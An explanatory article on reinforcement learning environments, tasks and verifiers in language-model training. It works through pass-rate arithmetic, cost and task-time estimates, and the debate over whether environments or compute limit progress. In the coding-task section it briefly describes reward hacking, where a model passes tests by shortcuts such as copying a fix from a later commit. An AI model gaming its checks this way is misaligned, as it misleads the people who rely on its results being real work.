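# Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as a limiting input to AI training

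## Environments, tasks and verifiers in language-model training

A reinforcement learning environment, as AI companies now use the term, is a setting in which a language model can act, such as a folder of program code with a command line or a working copy of a travel website. The company gives the model a task, a checker scores the result, and training then makes the behaviour that scored well more common. This kind of training accounts for much of the recent progress of large language models in mathematics and programming. Many people in the field argue that the supply of environments, and of good tasks and checkers for them, now limits how fast models improve. Others think computing power is the limit, or doubt that more environments would help much. Judging between these views requires knowing how the training works, which involves little more than arithmetic.

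### From text to checkable tasks

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run a model over a very large body of text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text contains the right answer at every point, so nobody has to write questions or grade replies.

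Everything after that is post-training. In one part of it, supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by imitation, reproducing chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempt without an answer to copy, something scores the attempt, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. Companies were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more agreeable, with scores from a model of human preferences.

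The source of the score changed in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. The company said the constraints on scaling this method differed substantially from those on scaling pretraining, but did not specify them.

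The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more of its method. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no human-written solutions in between. Simple rules compared its final answers with the known ones and checked the format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. A longer preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the reasoning questions that DeepSeek assembled for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. This collection is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, so the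 available checkers limited what the model could practise.

Guo and colleagues argue in their conclusion that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock reasoning in a pretrained model. They explicitly exclude large-scale human annotation from this list. Text still matters in this account because the ability must already be latent in the pretrained model, but the scarce input is now questions whose answers a machine can check.

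### A coding task, taken apart

In one type of task, a model has to fix a bug in an open-source program. The task's builder takes the program's repository, which holds its code and change history, and sets it to a commit (a saved state) in which the bug is still present. The prompt contains a description of the bug and a request to fix it. The model can use tools to list, read and edit files and to run commands. When it stops, a script runs a set of tests, some of which failed before the model's changes and some of which passed. The attempt scores 1 if all of them now pass and 0 otherwise.

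The *environment* consists of the actions available to the model and the files, tools or simulated application that those actions affect. In this example, it is the operating system, the tools and the repository, which builders often ship together as a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. The *verifier* turns an attempt into a reward. Here it is the test script, but it can also be a rule that compares answers, or a second model that grades against a rubric. The *task* is the prompt together with its verifier. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from reading the prompt to the final state of the files, and the *pass rate* is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, so a bug that one model cannot fix may be trivial for its successor.

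A solution can pass the tests without doing the job well. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. One researcher they quote pointed out that many solutions pass the same tests, though some make much better engineering choices. The verifier gives them all the same score. It may also reward an attempt that skipped the work, for example by copying the repair from a later commit. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

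For office software, most of the work is in building the environment, such as a working imitation of Excel. Each new task then needs only a prompt ("make a pivot table of revenue by region"), a data file and a reference solution to compare with the result. A copy of a holiday-rental site works similarly. The model receives a structured description of the page, replies with clicks and typing, and has to find, for example, the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates. According to Barber and Denain, one such environment might have hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more commonly has one, because setting a repository to a given state takes relatively little work. Most mathematics problems need no environment, only a question and an answer.

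This makes counts hard to interpret. A thousand environments could mean a thousand bugs or several hundred thousand spreadsheet exercises. People also use the word "environment" differently. Some in the industry use it for a single container with its one task, and others for a whole collection of containers. In older reinforcement learning theory, the environment includes the reward function and the set of starting situations, and a task is one of those situations. *The Training Grounds*, a taxonomy that Hanchung Lee published in March 2026, uses a broader definition that includes the set of tasks, the software connecting the model to its tools, the verifier, the stored state and the configuration. To compare two figures for the supply of environments, a reader needs to know which of these things each figure counts.

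### One training step

Most published recipes for this kind of training build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier paper on mathematics. In one step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the model attempted each of 32 questions 16 times. The attempts differed because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scored all 512 rollouts, and the system then compared each score with the others for the same question.

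Write $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts on one task. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update changes the weights so that the words in the successful rollouts become more probable and those in the failed ones less so, with a cap that keeps any one update from going too far. Then the next batch begins, with a slightly different model.

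The group mean estimates how well the model usually does on this task. Older methods trained a second network to make that estimate, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that the group comparison removes the need to train and store one. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so if an agent takes two hundred actions and fails, all of them get the same number.

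Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, since those have the smallest standard deviations, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This may not matter much in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared dividing by the standard deviation within each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed similarly.

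### Which tasks carry a signal

If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it.) The task therefore doesn't change the weights, although generating its rollouts takes just as much compute.

The chance of avoiding this is easy to work out for a pass-or-fail verifier. If the pass rate is $p$, all $G$ rollouts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains both outcomes with probability

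$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

The row for 2% explains a rule of thumb among builders. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 2%, roughly six in every seven groups of eight are wasted, while a group of 64 usually contains a success. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, about 50 at 2%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Builders also distrust a pass rate of zero because the task may be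 broken. One founder would accept such a task only if a person had solved it blind.

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that uniform groups, in which every attempt at a task earns the same reward, mostly result from too few samples. In their test, a small mathematics model solved 26.5% of problems on one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. They spend more rollouts on hard tasks and fewer on easy ones, and report learning up to twice as fast on the same total budget. This helps with tasks the model can occasionally solve, but a single success among many failures may still be a poor training signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups and draws new tasks until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) derives mathematically that on very hard tasks this filtering mainly strengthens the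 push away from the wrong answers the model produced, and does little to reinforce the rare right one.

The formula explains much less at high pass rates. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts still contains both successes and failures 94% of the time, so a lack of signal cannot be the reason to discard the task. The likelier reason is that the model would learn more if the rollouts were spent on harder tasks. If so, the right threshold depends on which other tasks are available, and a laboratory short of harder tasks should keep its old ones longer. Published thresholds vary. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped tasks only at a pass rate of 90%, and their model ended up better than one that went on sampling every task. Xiong and colleagues mention a team that kept only problems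 with two to five correct answers out of eight.

Training on a task, or on similar ones, raises its pass rate, so tasks that were useful at the start of a run can become too easy. *DAPO* found that the share of questions the model answered correctly on every attempt kept rising through the run, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch. Adding a rule to replace these questions raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change tested. Replacing questions requires extra rollouts, which a chart of learning steps does not show; *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a factor of five as an example.

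A task therefore stops being useful for training once a model can solve it reliably, and a stronger successor may solve it reliably from the start. This loss is partly offset because models begin to succeed occasionally at tasks that no model could do before. One interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that new ones become learnable as old ones stop being useful. A stock of tasks built for one generation of models therefore has to include tasks well beyond that generation's abilities, or someone has to keep building new ones.

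### What it means for an input to be binding

An input to AI training is *binding* if spending more on it would raise capability more than spending the same money on anything else. Reinforcement learning needs both verifiers and electricity, but an input can be necessary without being binding. Total spending on an input does not show whether it is binding, since a binding input can take up a small part of the budget.

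Guo and colleagues listed hard questions, a reliable verifier and computing power side by side, as though a developer simply needs all three. The dispute over environments is about which of them to spend additional money on. People can disagree about this in good faith because, as the arithmetic above shows, tasks and computing power partly substitute for each other. A laboratory with plenty of chips can extract a signal from tasks at a 2% pass rate by running 50 rollouts where 3 would do at 50%, and a laboratory with few chips can pay people to write tasks nearer the middle of the range. But more rollouts can't make up for an impossible task or a verifier that accepts wrong answers. The balance can also shift over time, because a laboratory that buys more chips uses up its existing tasks faster.

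## The case that environments are the limiting input

Pretraining could draw on text that people had already written for other purposes. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that no comparable stock of tasks with checkers exists, so builders have to make most of them from scratch. Because of this difference, some people think environments limit AI progress. They expect that without more and better tasks, much of the computing power that laboratories add to reinforcement learning will be wasted.

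### Who makes the case

Mechanize, which builds environments and sells them to leading AI laboratories, has argued for this view at the greatest length. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, all came from Epoch AI, according to The Decoder. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) points out that Google's AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, program and translate. The comparison shows that training material decides what a model learns to do, but leaves open whether good material is now scarcer than chips.

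They point to work that models still do badly, such as infrastructure engineering. A simple test can confirm that a server runs under controlled conditions, but an infrastructure engineer has to keep systems running through faults, attacks and growth in traffic. They argue that tasks rewarding this ability need full-time specialists who know the job and can spend months on the design. They call these specialists' tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress.

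Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report, similarly conclude that high-quality data is a "uniquely important resource" for scaling reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team got noticeable gains from fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of reinforcement learning. But the questions could not repeat any from the previous stage, had to be as hard as possible while staying within the model's reach, and had to span many subjects. Meeting such conditions takes heavy filtering and many trial runs of the model, and laboratories also recruit scientists with doctorates to write questions. Patel and Kourabi focus less exclusively on data than Mechanize does, since they also call reinforcement learning inefficient in its use of compute and list access to compute among the constraints on model development.

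A 2026 report attributes OpenAI's progress over the 18 months from o1 to the GPT-5 series, all on one base model, to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. This example can be used to argue that either compute or environments are the limiting input, because the extra compute needed tasks to run on.

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and cite the researcher Kevin Lu's argument that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued AI progress. Their evidence is 18 interviews, nine held as calls and nine answered in writing. Another four people reviewed the findings without adding to them. Some interviewees worked at "neolabs", a term for newer model developers such as Cursor. Barber and Denain asked what environments and tasks look like, how laboratories use them, what makes a good one and where the field is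 heading. They quote people by role, not by name, and often report agreement among "multiple interviewees" without a count.

Most of what these people said about bottlenecks concerns the production of environments. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck that people see", and a founder also said that difficulty making enough tasks at the required quality held back the company's revenue. If that is typical, laboratories want more good tasks than sellers can deliver, which is evidence of a shortage. But none of the four questions was about whether a laboratory would gain more from spending another million dollars on tasks or on chips.

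The interviews also don't fit well with Mechanize's account of what is scarce. The founder who spoke of quality said experts aren't that hard to find, and the hard part is managing them and checking their work. A neolab researcher worried about contractors who have a language model do the work without saying so. Low-quality environments seem plentiful. A laboratory researcher complained that people build buggy copies of websites with AI coding tools, leaving "a large amount of useless bad environments out there".

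Many of those who argue that environments are the limiting input also sell them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 new companies that supply environments, almost all of them at the earliest funding stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, while others copy websites or imitate office software. Older data suppliers such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Laboratories also build their own, and software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners for environments based on their products. Sellers know better than outsiders how much demand goes unmet, so their testimony is some evidence of a shortage, but they are worse placed to judge what a laboratory could have achieved by spending the money on chips.

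### How much practice a large training run would need

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate the size of the shortage in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They compare current reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers had to tune a model separately for each narrow task. They expect that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, although this depends on how much varied training helps with unfamiliar work.

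They measure the necessary supply in task-time, the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks. By their account, DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take 50,000 hours, or a little under six years of continuous work. The reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* discusses a figure five times as large, $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built.

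Barnett and colleagues then suppose that a laboratory uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as frontier developers use for pretraining, which they estimate at about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is a thousand times DeepSeek's amount, so they multiply six years by a thousand. They round the resulting 6,000 years up to 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude.

A formula shows what this multiplication takes for granted. Let $C$ be the total compute, $G$ the group size, $E$ the number of epochs (passes through the whole set of tasks) and $c$ the compute for one rollout. Each task uses up $G \times E \times c$, so the budget covers $C/(GEc)$ tasks. If each takes a person time $t$, the task-time needed is

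$$T = \frac{C\,t}{G\,E\,c}.$$

Barnett and colleagues say they hold the group size and number of epochs at DeepSeek's values. For simple multiplication to work, compute per rollout must also stay proportional to human time per task. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Task-time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,700 years |
| Two minutes per problem instead of five | 2,300 years |
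| Fifteen minutes per problem | 17,000 years |
| Half the group size | 11,000 years |
| Four times the group size | 1,400 years |
| Five times as many epochs | 1,100 years |
| Ten times the compute per rollout, same human time | 570 years |
| 208,000 original problems instead of 600,000 | 2,000 years |

The last row uses DeepSeek's own figures. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. The reasoning collections DeepSeek lists total only 88,000 questions, which would lower the estimate to about 800 years.

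The assumption about compute per rollout looks the least safe. Larger models use more compute per token, and longer reasoning produces more tokens. If part of a thousandfold increase in compute goes into these, the supply of tasks doesn't have to grow a thousandfold. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on future group sizes and epochs. Still, even the lowest figure in the table is a hundred times the task-time they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, so changing any one assumption still leaves a need for many more tasks.

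The 10,000 years of task-time count every hour of the day, so they equal about 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Barnett and colleagues compare their figure to the making of Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, which each took around 10,000 years of human effort. If those are ordinary working years, the training run would require as much work as about four such projects. Task-time measures the work the model would practise, and building the tasks may take far more or far less time. A builder can copy a five-minute problem from a textbook in seconds or spend a day inventing a new one.

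The calculation also starts from a given amount of compute and estimates how many tasks would be needed to use it, so it can't show that using that much compute on reinforcement learning is wise. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that it is, because compute accounts for most of the cost of training and reinforcement learning on this scale would bring large gains without adding much to the total cost.

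### Why cheap tasks might waste compute

Two months later the same three authors turned from the number of tasks to their price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, begin with the cost of training on a single task. A rollout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, averaged about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, rollouts on the newest training tasks already averaged around 100,000, and they cite an Epoch AI finding that lengths were growing fivefold a year. So they assumed 500,000 tokens a year ahead. For the price they took the $15 that xAI charged customers for a million output tokens from its Grok 4 model. With 64 rollouts per task,

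$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480.$$

Laboratories reuse tasks across research and production runs, and five uses bring a task's lifetime total to $2,400. At the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, the total is $480, which fits the authors' view that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient. The $2,400 was therefore a forecast for 2026, although Barber and Denain later repeated it as an estimate of what laboratories spend.

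The more a laboratory spends on compute per task, the more it can justify paying for better tasks. For example, a laboratory might choose between a $100 task and a better $500 one, spending $2,400 on compute in either case. The totals are $2,500 and $2,900, so the better task is worth its price if the model learns at least 16% more from it. If the compute cost only $100, the totals would be $200 and $600, and the model would have to learn three times as much from the better task. Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

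They infer that laboratories will raise spending per task on both inputs in proportion, and they predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The proportions need a further assumption. Let $d$ be the price of a task, $c$ the compute the laboratory will spend on it, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which learning rises when the price rises by 1%. A laboratory that can buy as many tasks as it wants gets the most learning per dollar where

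$$\varepsilon = \frac{d}{d + c}.$$

Spending equal amounts on the task and on compute is right only if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, meaning that doubling the price of a task raises what the model learns from it by about 40%. If doubling the price adds only about 6%, the laboratory should spend about a tenth as much on the task as on compute. Erdil and colleagues give no measurement of this relationship. Their argument is a good reason not to skimp on tasks for a costly run, but it does not justify a price of several thousand dollars per task. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put prices at $200 to $2,000.

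### The dispute over the $2,400

The lifetime cost also depends on the group size, token price and rollout length. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's preprint gives 16 rollouts per question, which would lower the lifetime cost to $600. A group of 64 is still realistic, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 rollouts. The token price and rollout lengths date from August 2025. With 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens and five uses, each additional dollar per million tokens adds $160 to the lifetime cost. The next table shows the cost over five uses for several rollout lengths, at the original token price and at a third of it.

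| Tokens per rollout | $15 per million, group of 64 | $5 per million, group of 64 | $5 per million, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $96 | $32 | $8 |
| 100,000 | $480 | $160 | $40 |
| 500,000 | $2,400 | $800 | $200 |
| 2,000,000 | $9,600 | $3,200 | $800 |

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) made a similar estimate before seeing Mechanize's. He guessed that a laboratory would run 100 to 1,000 rollouts on a hard software task at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total, and agreed that spending of the same order on the environment could be reasonable. When a commenter pointed him to the Mechanize essay, he replied that the essay was right about the direction but overstated average spending per environment a year later by perhaps ten times or more.

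jsd then worked out where the two estimates parted. Five uses of 64 rollouts make 320, well inside Greenblatt's range, so the difference had to lie in the cost of a rollout, which was $7.50 for Mechanize and at most $1 for Greenblatt. jsd thought the higher figure plausible because rollouts on hard software tasks often run to millions of tokens.

Greenblatt answered that companies also train on many smaller tasks, which need fewer tokens, and that the prices they charge customers can easily be three times what they pay for the compute. He conceded that the gap narrows a good deal for the hardest software tasks. Erdil and colleagues had justified the list price as an opportunity cost, since a laboratory could sell the same computing time to customers. That argument requires a customer for the time. Patel and Kourabi describe a laboratory that generates training data on chips left idle outside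 peak hours. The list price is much too high for those hours, though it may be about right for a laboratory that has to turn customers away.

Greenblatt also expected spending on environments to stay around a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning, and said a larger gap wouldn't surprise him. He argued that companies have an industrial process for buying more compute but would struggle to scale up spending on environments effectively in a short time. His forecast counts against Mechanize's forecast of what laboratories will pay. But it fits the broader claim that environments are scarce, because if money can't quickly buy good environments, spending on them will stay low even when laboratories badly want more.

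A reader of the same post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Greenblatt's compute figure was ten or a hundred times too low. The reader assumed about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or about 10,000 rollouts in total. That number would suit an environment with many tasks, but with a single task the model would get the same problem at every step.

### Replication training as a source of supply

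Together, the two Mechanize estimates imply a cost of about $15 billion, since six thousand years of task-time amounts to more than six million eight-hour tasks at $2,400 each. A laboratory that wants both quantity and quality needs either much longer tasks or a cheap source of good ones.

Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model rebuilds existing software. The task's builder supplies a detailed specification and a working version of the program, called the reference implementation. The model writes its own version, and the verifier checks whether it behaves identically to the reference. They suggest starting with command-line tools for obscure hashing or encryption algorithms, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

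This approach is appealing because the internet holds a great deal of software, much as it held text for pretraining. The original program also gives the right output for any input, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand. Barnett and colleagues envision projects that would each take a human developer about a month. At 170 working hours each, about 300,000 of them would supply the 6,000 years. They expect a model trained on such projects to learn to read instructions closely, notice and fix its own earlier mistakes, and keep going when a half-finished result looks good enough.

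They admit that comprehensive tests are still difficult to write and take substantial engineering. Two programs can agree on every input that the tests try and still differ on others, so the requirement that a program "behaves identically" is only as strict as the tests are thorough. This limits how much replication can cut the cost of a task, because much of the work on the verifier remains even when the reference program is free. Erdil and colleagues, writing two months later, expected laboratories to move from procedurally generated tasks to ones that experts make individually, which suggests they did not expect software to supply good tasks with little human effort.

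Barnett and colleagues also grant that exact copying is somewhat artificial. Programmers do it when they move software to a new system or rewrite an old one, but most of their work starts without a finished program to match. A model could become very good at building software to a precise specification and still be poor at deciding what to build. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, because skill at coding does not necessarily carry over to management or to planning outside software. They present the method as a bridge to whatever comes next.

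## The case that compute and thin reward signals are the limit

Even if good tasks were free, a lab would still have to pay for rollouts. A rollout on a hard task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and produce only a single pass or fail. Those who see compute and thin rewards as the limit argue that reinforcement learning is slow and expensive because each rollout provides so little training signal for the compute it uses, and that more tasks wouldn't change this.

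### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the research group Oxford Martin AIGI, the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes the problem in terms of information, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pretraining, picking the right token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model could learn at most that much from each token. A model that already predicts text well learns less from each one, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

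A pass-or-fail verifier gives at most one bit, and only when the whole rollout is over. If the pass rate is $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a pass rate of 2%, this comes to 0.113 + 0.029, or about 0.14 bits, because nearly every rollout ends in the failure that anyone would have predicted. Suppose the rollout has 500,000 tokens, the length that Erdil and colleagues assumed for 2026. The model then gets one bit for every 3.5 million tokens it generates, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would offer about ten million times as much.

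| Pass rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Tokens per bit, rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Tokens per bit, rollouts of 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 | 44 million |
| 2% | 0.14 | 71,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Ord himself estimates the loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He assumes that each rollout yields the full bit of information, and that rollout lengths range from over 10,000 tokens for models of o1's generation to over a million for tasks that would take a person an hour or two.

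Choosing better tasks helps only to a limited extent. Tasks with a 50% pass rate yield seven times as much information per rollout as tasks with a 2% pass rate, but lengthening rollouts from 10,000 tokens to 500,000 spreads that information across fifty times as many tokens. Laboratories want models to work independently for longer, so Ord expects the problem to get worse.

### Why a few bits may be enough

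Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. He also grants that much of what a model learns from text is of very little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) turns this concession into a full objection, finding Ord's argument hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning works. Training often takes a model from barely managing a kind of task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and strong gains can appear within ten. The post proposes that next-token prediction spreads its many bits over every word, including those that don't affect whether the attempt succeeds, while a reward's few bits all concern success. As evidence, it notes that training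 a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal at every token.

The same post accepts that reinforcement learning gives a model little information. It can sharpen a skill the model almost has, but could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want, a stage known as mid-training, so that some rollouts succeed. A reward for one kind of task also carries no signal about any other. Ord, who argues the opposite side, reaches much the same view, that reinforcement learning gives great depth in the areas developers choose but little of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with each larger pretrained model. If both are right, thin rewards make the supply of tasks more important, because a laboratory would need suitable tasks for every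 skill it cared about.

Developers can also try to get more than one bit out of a rollout. A verifier that counts how many of ten tests passed has eleven possible results, so it can carry up to about 3.5 bits. A process reward scores the individual steps of an attempt. In self-distillation, a model with access to feedback or a correct solution supplies word-by-word targets for its own unaided attempt. Ord doubts that partial credit would yield more than a few useful bits, and DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 without much success. The weak results from imitating successful rollouts are another reason not to assume that a denser signal is better. But where these methods do work, someone had to build a more informative verifier, so part of the apparent compute problem is a shortage of good verifiers.

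### What the published curves show

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, rests on two charts that OpenAI published with o1 rather than on counting bits. Both plot accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to think about a problem. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

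Accuracy in both charts rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The slope for training is half the slope for inference, so training compute must increase 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this pattern. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute that runs through o1 and on to o3.

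The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it started so small. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute as pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which he considers infeasible. In the first version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, he expected a further tenfold increase to bring one more jump in reasoning ability. A month later he allowed for "another jump or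 two" from an increase of ten or a hundred times.

A few charts, nearly all from one company and mostly about one mathematics contest, are thin evidence for this conclusion. The comparison with inference also somewhat undervalues training. Ord himself says reinforcement learning enabled models to use chains of thought about 30 times longer, so a laboratory can't skip the training and buy inference instead.

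The low information content of reward signals doesn't explain the slope very well either. If reinforcement learning always yielded 1/10,000 as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. A flatter curve requires the information per unit of compute to keep falling during training. This could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. A shortage of tasks could also flatten the curve, since a laboratory that increases compute much faster than its stock of tasks should expect diminishing returns. OpenAI's charts don't show whether this happened, because they report the compute used but not the number of tasks.

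### A ceiling, measured on fixed tasks

Ord presumes that his straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the whole curve, in a study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They model the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. With $B = 2$, close to the value for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, a model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that can add at most the last 1%.

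The largest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the second half of the run. Such forecasts let a laboratory compare recipes without running each one to full length. They also showed that some recipes that look better early on level off at lower performance.

Several choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised it substantially. Larger batches and a larger model helped too, and the larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to average the loss across rollouts and whether the chips that generate rollouts have to wait for the chips that update the weights,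 mostly affected how fast training approached the ceiling. This division isn't clean, because when Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

When they raised the limit on a rollout from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, early progress slowed, which fits the argument that each token in a longer rollout carries less information. But the performance ceiling also rose. In this experiment, at least, thin rewards are a better explanation for the speed of learning than for its limit.

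Khatri and colleagues ran their main experiments on one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 for testing. Spending more compute meant going through the same problems again, and they state that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. The study therefore doesn't test whether $A$ would rise with ten times as many problems, and they leave scaling laws for training data to future work. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 required neither new tasks nor more rollouts, which is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting plateaus in general.

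### Splitting a budget between tasks, rollouts and steps

With a fixed budget, a laboratory can put more tasks in each step, make more rollouts on each task, or take more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours comparing these options on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They write the total number of rollouts as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

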